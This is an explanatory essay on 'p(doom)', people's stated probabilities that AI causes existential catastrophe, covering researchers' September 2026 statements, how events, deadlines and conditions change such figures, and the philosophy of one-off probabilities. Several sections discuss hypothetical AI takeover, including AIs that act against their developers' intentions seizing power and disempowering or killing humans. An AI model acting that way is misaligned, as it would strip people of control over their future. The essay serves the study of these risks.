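# Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe as a measure of expert belief

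## What p(doom) is and why people state it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people count only human extinction as doom, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his p(doom) below 0.01%, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his above 99.9%.

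People used the term p(doom) mainly in and around AI research until September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought it to a mass audience.

### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts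 reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to find one. GDN Online reported that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how the extinction would happen, two qualifications that got less attention.

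This is a fairly well-specified forecast for a social media post. It has an event (everyone dies, and AI is the cause), a deadline (roughly September 2036) and a minimum probability instead of a point estimate. Other statements from the same weeks are less specific. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, gave no number and widened the event to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted at length. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did give a number, though not in reply to Hubinger. In one of the video testimonials that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected, he put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". A Reuters story of 29 September, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing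 self-improving systems despite safety risk*, reported his view but mentioned no deadline, so someone could share it and still put the chance of extinction in the coming decade at only 2%.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, had published separate numbers for several versions of the catastrophe. This time he described the risk without a number. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die", whereas Hubinger had referred to all people.

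Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, took up the question on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. He thought 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), gave a fuller account of the interview, in which Hinton also dismissed 1% as silly and said the danger might now be ten years away or less. (The site credited Hubinger's figure to Coxon, whose quoted posts contain no percentage.)

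Hinton's remarks are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can make a sensible estimate, it is unclear what rules out 1%. Perhaps he thinks the evidence is too weak to choose between 8% and 30% but strong enough to exclude numbers near zero. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, took a similar position in 2023 when he gave his p(doom) as 10–90%, which excludes only the two ends of the scale.

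### From a forum comment to a public number

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, probability and the risks of AI. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of A. For more than a decade, the term remained a shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among the forum's readers and AI researchers.

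Use of p(doom) spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told an interviewer that he put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%. Journalists started asking executives for their estimates. By 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard had named its record label p(doom) Records.

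Hubinger's figure was not new in September 2026. Axios pointed out that Hinton had long given 10–20%, that Elon Musk had given a figure as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". But the audience had changed, and so had people's interpretation of the number. Inside a laboratory, people can use 10% to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most other people compare it with the risks they accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and by that standard 10% is intolerable.

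### From an event to a figure

A headline percentage for AI catastrophe is the result of several steps, and an error or ambiguity can enter at any of them. Someone names an event, and a person reports a number based on their belief about it. Researchers may then combine that number with other people's and, if the deadline is soon enough, test it against what happened.

Whether two estimates conflict depends on the events they describe. One person could hold both Amodei's 25% for things going very badly and Hubinger's 10% or more for extinction within a decade, because the first event is broader than the second. Other estimates do conflict. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. These systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less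 than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must give the broader event at least a 10% chance. Different definitions therefore can't explain the gap between Hubinger's figure and the project's forecast for 2050.

A person who states a p(doom) is reporting a *credence*, a degree of belief in a proposition expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. This can be either their independent impression or their view after taking other people's opinions into account. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as the first and 10–20% as the second. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", and a speaker who gives only one number seldom says which kind it is.

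*Elicitation* is the procedure used to obtain a person's credence, including the question, the response format and any training beforehand. A television interview is a crude form of it. When an interviewer in 2023 asked Hinton to put a number on AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%. A questionnaire with a box marked "%" leaves less room for that reply, and most people will enter a number even if they had none in mind beforehand. A *framing effect* is a change in the answer caused by wording or format that should not matter to the belief. If a researcher asks half of a large group for the chance that humanity survives the century and the other half for the chance that it does not, the two average answers should add up to about 100%, so a total of 120% would show that the wording had affected them.

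People also report probabilities as *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or one to nine. The common phrase "one in ten odds" mixes up the two scales. Odds are useful near 0% and 100%, where percentages make large differences look small. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by about 4%.

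*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Political and economic forecasts had often been too vague to mark right or wrong. Tetlock made them checkable, in Harford's summary, by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The people with the best records on short-range questions in the resulting tournaments are known as *superforecasters*. Harford notes that waiting for the outcome is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that all humans will die.

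### Three collections of answers

Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton chose or agreed to speak, so nobody can infer from their statements what the field as a whole believes. Three larger projects asked many people the same questions.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, conducted the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The survey, also called the AI Impacts survey, went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them responded in 2023.

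The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other large risks made forecasts alone, argued over them in teams and then revised them.

The same institute has run a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. The panel consists of computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions for comparison.

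### What people use the number for

Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, asks what forecasts of this kind are meant to achieve. The most common purpose of a prediction, he says, is small talk, such as guessing who will win the Champions League. Some forecasters want attention, which Harford thinks AI companies now get at the expense of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Others want a reputation. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, used a method inspired by Isaac Newton that worked poorly, but he advertised his successes heavily and prospered. Harford also retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about the court astrologer of Louis XI. The king, who planned to have him executed, asked him to predict his own death, and the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. Harford comes last to predictions that help people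 make decisions, and his examples are traffic and weather, where data are plentiful.

People can use a stated p(doom) to communicate a belief, to persuade others or to inform a decision, and one sentence often does all three. A number is more precise than an adjective. A reader can't tell, for example, whether Christiano's "meaningful risk" means 2% or 40%. Some critics think that having a number at all mostly signals that the speaker belongs to the circle that takes AI risk seriously.

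Hinton is unusually open about stating a probability of AI catastrophe to persuade people. In August he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", while giving 10–20% himself, as Scribner reports. In September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called such predictions irresponsible and without scientific basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Hinton replied in an October interview with *The Guardian*, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) relayed in Chinese, that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported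 in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Huang's objection has some force against the number as a measurement, but less if Hinton uses it as a warning, as he says he does, because a warning only has to be right that the danger is substantial.

But a speaker who picks a number for its effect may not believe it, and observers disagree about whether such numbers are too high or too low. Many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, a way to make Anthropic's products seem all-powerful weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt. He said executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he hears them express fear in private. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Outsiders cannot check these insiders' accounts of private conversations, but the accounts show that speakers may also state numbers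 lower than they believe.

A rough estimate of p(doom) is enough for some decisions. In Hinton's car example, a sensible passenger would refuse to get in whether the risk was 3%, 10% or 30%. Economists who model the trade-off between AI's benefits and its dangers have likewise found that even a small existential risk would justify large investments in safety. But a government choosing between particular safeguards needs to know how much each would lower the risk, which it cannot learn from a single overall probability. Harford gives the example of a mainframe computer manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate and still have been little help, because the planners had not thought seriously about what form that power would take, and much of it went into laptops and game consoles. A regulator who accepted Hubinger's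 10% would have much the same problem, because Hubinger's post did not explain how the extinction would happen.

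## Which event, by when and under what condition

Two researchers who agree about everything AI might do could still state different p(doom)s, because each has to choose which outcomes count as doom, by what date they must happen, and what to assume about how AI develops and how people respond to it. Each also has to decide whether to report their own conclusion or adjust it towards what others think.

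Paul Christiano's answers from April 2023 show how much the choice of event matters. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and he gave a list of probabilities because he thought the answer depended on the version of the question. In his list, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

| Outcome | Probability | How Christiano broke it down |
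|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

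The outcomes overlap, and a takeover that soon kills most people belongs in all three rows. Christiano could have given his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without changing any of his views. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the 20% and the 46%. Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend relying on that one either.

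### The event

Christiano's 46% is much higher than his 20% because it includes futures in which most people survive. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems that don't share human values end up governing the world. This could happen without anyone dying, and the result might not be terrible, but people would have lost control over their future.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. A risk is existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, which covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. "Affects" is a loose test, and the paper's examples of catastrophe include mass unemployment. The XPT used a stricter test, under which AI had to kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert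 still gave this event 12% and human extinction 3%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* The median superforecaster gave 2% and 0.4%.

A forecaster who has estimated the chance of AI takeover needs a second estimate to get the chance of extinction from it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction within the next 300 years would be about 25%. He attributes most of that risk to industrial expansion that destroys the conditions people need to live. If he is right, someone who thinks takeover is 40% likely should put extinction by that route at about 10%. Two people who share this view could therefore state p(doom)s of 40% and 10%, because one counts any takeover as doom and the other counts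 only extinction.

Greenblatt also estimates that takeover would kill about 50% of people "in expectation", which is an average over outcomes. He puts the chance that everyone dies if AI takes over at 25%, and in the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half. This could easily be misquoted as a 50% chance of extinction, which is twice his estimate.

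Greenblatt's 25% depends heavily on a guess about the AIs' motives. Keeping humans alive would take a minute fraction of the resources AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight reason to do it might be enough, and he thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have one. A commenter on the post put that chance at no more than 10–15%. For someone with that view, takeover usually means extinction, so it matters much less which of the two a p(doom) refers to.

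When a speaker gives both a narrow and a broad estimate, dividing the narrow one by the broad one shows how much of their p(doom) comes from the narrower outcome. Christiano gives a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity ruins its future, so the deaths account for 43% of his total. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which is at least 75% of his total. Christiano's p(doom) is nearly four times Buterin's, but mass death makes up a much smaller share of it.

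A stated probability also depends on which causes of catastrophe it counts. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems that humans can no longer control. Some of the deaths in Christiano's list come from wars in a period of rapid change soon after powerful AI arrives, and a strict reader might say AI didn't cause those. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a one in ten chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. But as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out, he doesn't appear to state precisely what "unaligned" means, so it is hard to know which AI catastrophes he was counting.

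The largest collection of answers has the same problem. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions: one with no further limits, one limited to catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI, and one limited to the next 100 years. The median for each version was either 5% or 10%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of this probability belongs to literal extinction. She suspects the share is low, because some respondents wrote in about other risks and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction.

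Grace chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She warns that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A newspaper that reports the result as a 5% chance of extinction is claiming more than the survey found, because a researcher who answered 5% might put extinction alone at 4% or at 0.1%.

### The deadline

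The probability of a catastrophe can't be lower for a later deadline, because any catastrophe that has happened by 2036 has also happened by 2100. How much higher it is depends on how the risk is spread over time.

The simplest assumption is a *constant hazard*, meaning that each year carries the same chance of catastrophe, provided it hasn't happened already. If that yearly chance is *h*, the probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. As an illustration, take someone who gives 10% over ten years, and so a 90% chance of getting through each decade. From 2026 to 2100 there are 7.4 decades. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.9^7.4, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe. (Multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, which is too high because the catastrophe can happen only once.)

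The same formula also converts a probability for the whole period into a risk per decade. Someone who gives 10% over the whole 74 years implies a 90% chance of getting through all 7.4 decades. The chance of getting through one decade is then 0.9^(1/7.4), or 98.6%, which leaves a risk of about 1.4% per decade, a seventh of the first person's. Both people would answer "10%" if an interviewer didn't mention a date.

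If Anyone Builds It quotes estimates with very different time frames. When an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for her own chance of dying from AI before 2100, she said about 20%. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, counted from an event instead of a date, saying in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

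Assuming a constant hazard is reasonable for dangers such as asteroids, which are about as likely to strike in one decade as in the next. The assumption may be badly wrong for AI if most of the danger comes around a single transition, when AI systems first become able to overpower humanity. Christiano thinks almost all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of building powerful AI. On that view, the probability of catastrophe is higher for a later deadline mainly because the transition is more likely to have happened by then.

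Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of the transition by 2036 and a 95% chance by 2100, and that whenever it comes, it has a 20% chance of leading quickly to catastrophe. This person's p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, by 2036, and 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, by 2100. Under a constant hazard, 10% by 2036 would imply 54% by 2100. If the person were certain that the transition would come before 2036, both figures would be 20%. But someone who thinks that today's methods are a dead end, and that whatever replaces them will be hard to align, could give a probability near zero by 2036 and a high one by 2100.

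The danger might also last longer than a single transition. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that this point comes more than 50 years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Extinction could take longer still. If AIs took over in 2035 and the last humans died in 2200, a forecast of extinction by 2100 would be wrong even though a forecast of takeover by 2100 would be right.

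### The condition

When a deadline is counted from an event, it can be unclear whether the probability is conditional on that event. A probability for "most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI" could mean the chance that this ever happens, or the chance that it happens if people build such AI. The two are nearly the same for someone who is sure that people will build it, but someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance of that could give 2% for the first and 20% for the second.

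Alexander's figures show how much one person's probability can vary with the event, deadline and condition. He thinks it 20% likely that whichever AIs pass the point of no return first will want to wipe out humanity. That estimate has no deadline and assumes that some AI passes that point. His median guesses for the earlier stages suggest a crossing in about the mid-2040s. If the chance of a crossing by 2045 is 50%, and early crossings are as dangerous as late ones, the risk by 2045 is about 10%. If the AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that they permanently curtail its potential in some other way. Including that chance brings the probability of existential catastrophe, given a crossing, to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%.

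Alexander's 20% also assumes that companies keep up their current safety efforts. If they did only what normal corporate incentives encourage, he would raise it to 50%. Christiano's list gives a 15% chance that human-built systems take over, but in the discussion under his post he said he would put it at about 50% without any effort to avoid takeover. If nobody made any effort indefinitely, he would go to 80–90%. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, because so much depends on what counts as effort and because companies' voluntary measures are hard to separate from government regulation.

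Another participant in that discussion gave more than 95%, but on the assumption that whatever society tries is inadequate. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since a response that fails to prevent catastrophe is inadequate by definition. The gap between this figure and Christiano's 50% therefore doesn't measure how much the two disagreed, although Christiano thought they did disagree about how hard the technical problem would be.

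*If Anyone Builds It* raises a related objection to any single p(doom). A high number may mean that someone thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe, or that they think it can but won't. Listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up on preventing an avoidable catastrophe. An unconditional number is still a legitimate estimate of whether catastrophe will happen.

### One's own view or an adjusted one

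Hinton gave two figures in 2024, his own view of more than 50% and an adjusted 10–20%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first and Axios only the second, so readers of the book would conclude that Hinton expects catastrophe, while readers of Axios would conclude that he thinks it unlikely. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* also uses the lower range, but presents it as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

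People in the circles where p(doom) originated had worried about this ambiguity before the term existed. According to the wiki entry *Independent impression*, a commenter on the blog *Overcoming Bias* complained in 2008 that there was no accepted name for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, suggested "independent impression". In 2017 Gregory Lewis distinguished between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

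An independent impression can include other people's arguments, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. The boundary is unclear in practice. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his own impression, and an AI researcher who relies on a colleague's experiment could ask the same. The label "all-things-considered" can also mislead. Christiano applied it to his 2023 figures, but he meant that they took account of efforts to prevent catastrophe.

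The adjusted number is usually the better guide for making a decision, because it draws on more information. It is less useful for finding out what several people know. If one person's own view is 50% and another's is 10%, and each moves to the midpoint, both will report 30%. An observer would see two experts in agreement, and a third expert might move towards 30% as a result.

### A minimum specification

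Two people's probabilities are comparable if both people have completed the same sentence, such as "The probability that AI causes the death of every human by the end of 2100, given the safety efforts I expect, and before I adjust for other people's opinions, is __%." The wording can be changed to ask about takeover, or about a world without new regulation, as long as everyone answers the same version. "Takeover" and "disempowerment" need definitions, and so does the arrival of powerful AI if the deadline is counted from it.

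Hubinger specified the event and the deadline, but not what he assumed about governments and AI companies. His phrase "I personally think" also leaves unclear whether he had already adjusted his number for colleagues who disagree. To compare it with another speaker's 40% chance of takeover by 2100, a reader would need to know how likely that speaker thinks extinction is after a takeover, and how much of that risk falls before 2036.

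## What a probability means for an event that cannot be repeated

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone who doubted him could add up the same records. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% this way, because humanity has never gone extinct and could do so only once. Whether Hubinger's number is a probability in the same sense as Graunt's depends on what probabilities are.

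On the *frequency view*, a probability is a proportion within a group, called the *reference class*. The probability that a London child would die before the age of six, for example, is the share of London children who did. This view has trouble with single cases, because a coin tossed once and then melted down has landed heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises thought that probabilities belong to endless sequences of trials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, he therefore held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

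The strict frequentist objection to p(doom) rules out too much. By that standard, a surgeon's estimate of one patient's chances would also be meaningless, as would a forecaster's 30% probability that a particular government will fall this year, yet people make good use of such numbers.

Choosing a reference class, the group of cases in which the frequency is counted, is a harder problem. Someone's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the frequency view doesn't determine which figure is his own. AI-caused extinction could be grouped with failures of new technology or with extinctions of other species, or it could have no reference class at all. The Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that the problem affects every account of probability, because anyone who forms a belief about a one-off event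 must first decide what kind of event it is.

On the *subjective view*, a probability is a particular person's credence. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at this view independently in the late 1920s. The philosopher Donald Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that this view allows two reasonable people with the same evidence to have different credences. So Hubinger and LeCun each have their own probability of doom, and there is no single probability of doom apart from such individual credences.

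### Measuring a belief with a bet

The subjective view needs a way to turn a belief into a number. Ramsey rejected measuring belief by how strongly people feel, because they often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He firmly believes it will not poison him, but he has no feeling about it. Ramsey looked instead at what people are prepared to do, and both he and de Finetti used bets to measure belief.

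In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks Mr B to name a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, then decides whether Mr B must buy or sell the ticket at that price. Since Mr B doesn't know which he will have to do, he gains nothing by naming a price higher or lower than he thinks the ticket is worth. If he names 30 cents, the psychologist can therefore take his credence to be 30%. De Finetti had his students do this with Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else and nearly always did best.

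Some sets of prices guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses 2 cents either way. If the person were 49% confident in each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for 98 cents and collect $1, so they would again lose 2 cents.

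Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and credences that leave no room for one are *coherent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out theorems showing that credences permit a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability, given some restrictions on the bets. An incoherent person can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker. But Ramsey's deeper complaint was that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he thought absurd.

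### What coherence leaves open

Coherence rules out some combinations of probabilities, such as giving extinction a higher probability than a broader catastrophe that includes it. But it only requires each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. LeCun can be almost sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe and Yampolskiy almost sure that it will, and no bookmaker could exploit either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a "permissive epistemology" and notes that it would let someone be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe.

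The subjective view also has a rule for learning from evidence, but people who follow it may still disagree widely for a long time. Suppose two people agree that a finding is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten, so someone who started at 0.01% moves to 0.1%, and someone who started at 99% moves to 99.9%.

Ramsey thought coherence was not enough to make a belief reasonable. He imagined a person who habitually concludes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, and asked how confident it would be best for that person to be. He answered that the person's confidence should match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This test uses frequencies to judge beliefs without defining probability as frequency, but it works only when there are many similar cases, as there are with toadstools.

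### Bets on the end of the world

The betting method doesn't work for extinction, because a ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies is worth nothing to an owner who won't be alive to collect. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction should therefore refuse to pay a cent for the ticket and be willing to sell it for one. A psychologist who read that price as the person's credence would record roughly zero. People have still placed such bets, including a man in Britain who made one during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

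Bets on the end of the world usually pay the pessimist first, because a pessimist who is right could not collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. On Econlib (2017), Caplan called this primarily a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

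The bet is almost the same as a loan. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% should prefer the bank, since that loan would also go unpaid if everyone died. If the pessimist has no cheaper way to borrow and values money in 2030 exactly as much as money today, accepting the bet shows a credence in catastrophe above 50%, because only then is the expected repayment less than $100. If the same person discounts future money by 3% a year, any credence above about 27% is enough. At 5.5% a year, accepting makes sense even for someone with no fear of AI. *You can't really bet on doom* also observes that these bets depend on people's discount rates, so a person might accept because they fear catastrophe or only because they prefer to have money sooner.

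Impatience distorts a shorter bet less. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that he has paid Greg Colbourn $250 on the same terms, with $500 due in January 2030. Because this bet has less than four years to run, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold only from 50% to about 44%. Even so, an accepted bet shows at most which side of a threshold each party is on. Colbourn has also bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he put the probability of doom at about 90% if people build artificial general intelligence, and the other party put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but two people with probabilities of 60% and 20% might have agreed to similar terms.

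Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining a credence as the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not they ever make it. This makes the definition workable, but other people have to take the person's word for the price.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

A p(doom) can therefore be an accurate report of what someone believes, but whether the belief deserves any weight is a separate question. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, address it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts, but they think governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A state that wants to restrict the open release of AI models because a forecaster said 10% must be able to justify the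 10%. They consider inductive, deductive and subjective justifications, and think all of them fail.

Induction estimates a probability from past cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers' records it uses, which the insurer can tolerate. Tetlock has defended the same approach for political events that look unique, such as Greece leaving the euro, which a forecaster can compare with past failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can show how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

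Deducing a probability requires a model, and astronomers have a good one for asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for technological progress and politics. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't settle whether people could control such an AI.

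The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgement. After months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor say the experts' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might produce. They also don't think a good record of forecasting elections shows any skill at forecasting something so different.

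Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is the one about models, at least against a single overall number. Their argument about reference classes is weaker, because they concede that AI differs from other events in degree, and a poor analogy can still be evidence against some answers. If one doctor gave a patient a 12% chance of dying and another gave 0.25%, the patient would want to hear more from both. Similarly, the spread of expert opinion on AI shows that many of the experts are wrong, but it doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

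Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but this is also a judgement about an unprecedented event with no reference class, as a reader pointed out in a comment on their essay. They do say that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it won't persuade someone who thinks AI companies are already imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

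### Alexander's defence

Earlier in 2024, Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that happen once. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with it in principle. Its arguments don't all support the same conclusion.

One argument for using percentages is that they allow finer distinctions than words. Reaching Pluto by 2050 is very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but nobody would want to use the same phrase for both. A percentage scale has a hundred grades, compared with perhaps four in words. This argument applies equally well to AI. Alexander adds that the extra precision is informative, but his evidence comes from superforecasters' work on other questions.

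He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. He is right about what 50% means, but anyone relying on the number should care which coin it is. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin. For the biased coin, if the bias could have been anything, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts it at 11/12, or 92%. Alexander answers that listeners can ask how much thought went into a number, which works in conversation but is usually not possible for someone reading the number in a newspaper.

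Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using 17% than by guessing or by always adding five points to the team's number. Alexander sees no reason not to call this number the chance of impeachment, and offers the word "shmrobability" to anyone who objects. He then uses the word himself, giving a 20% "shmrobability" that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

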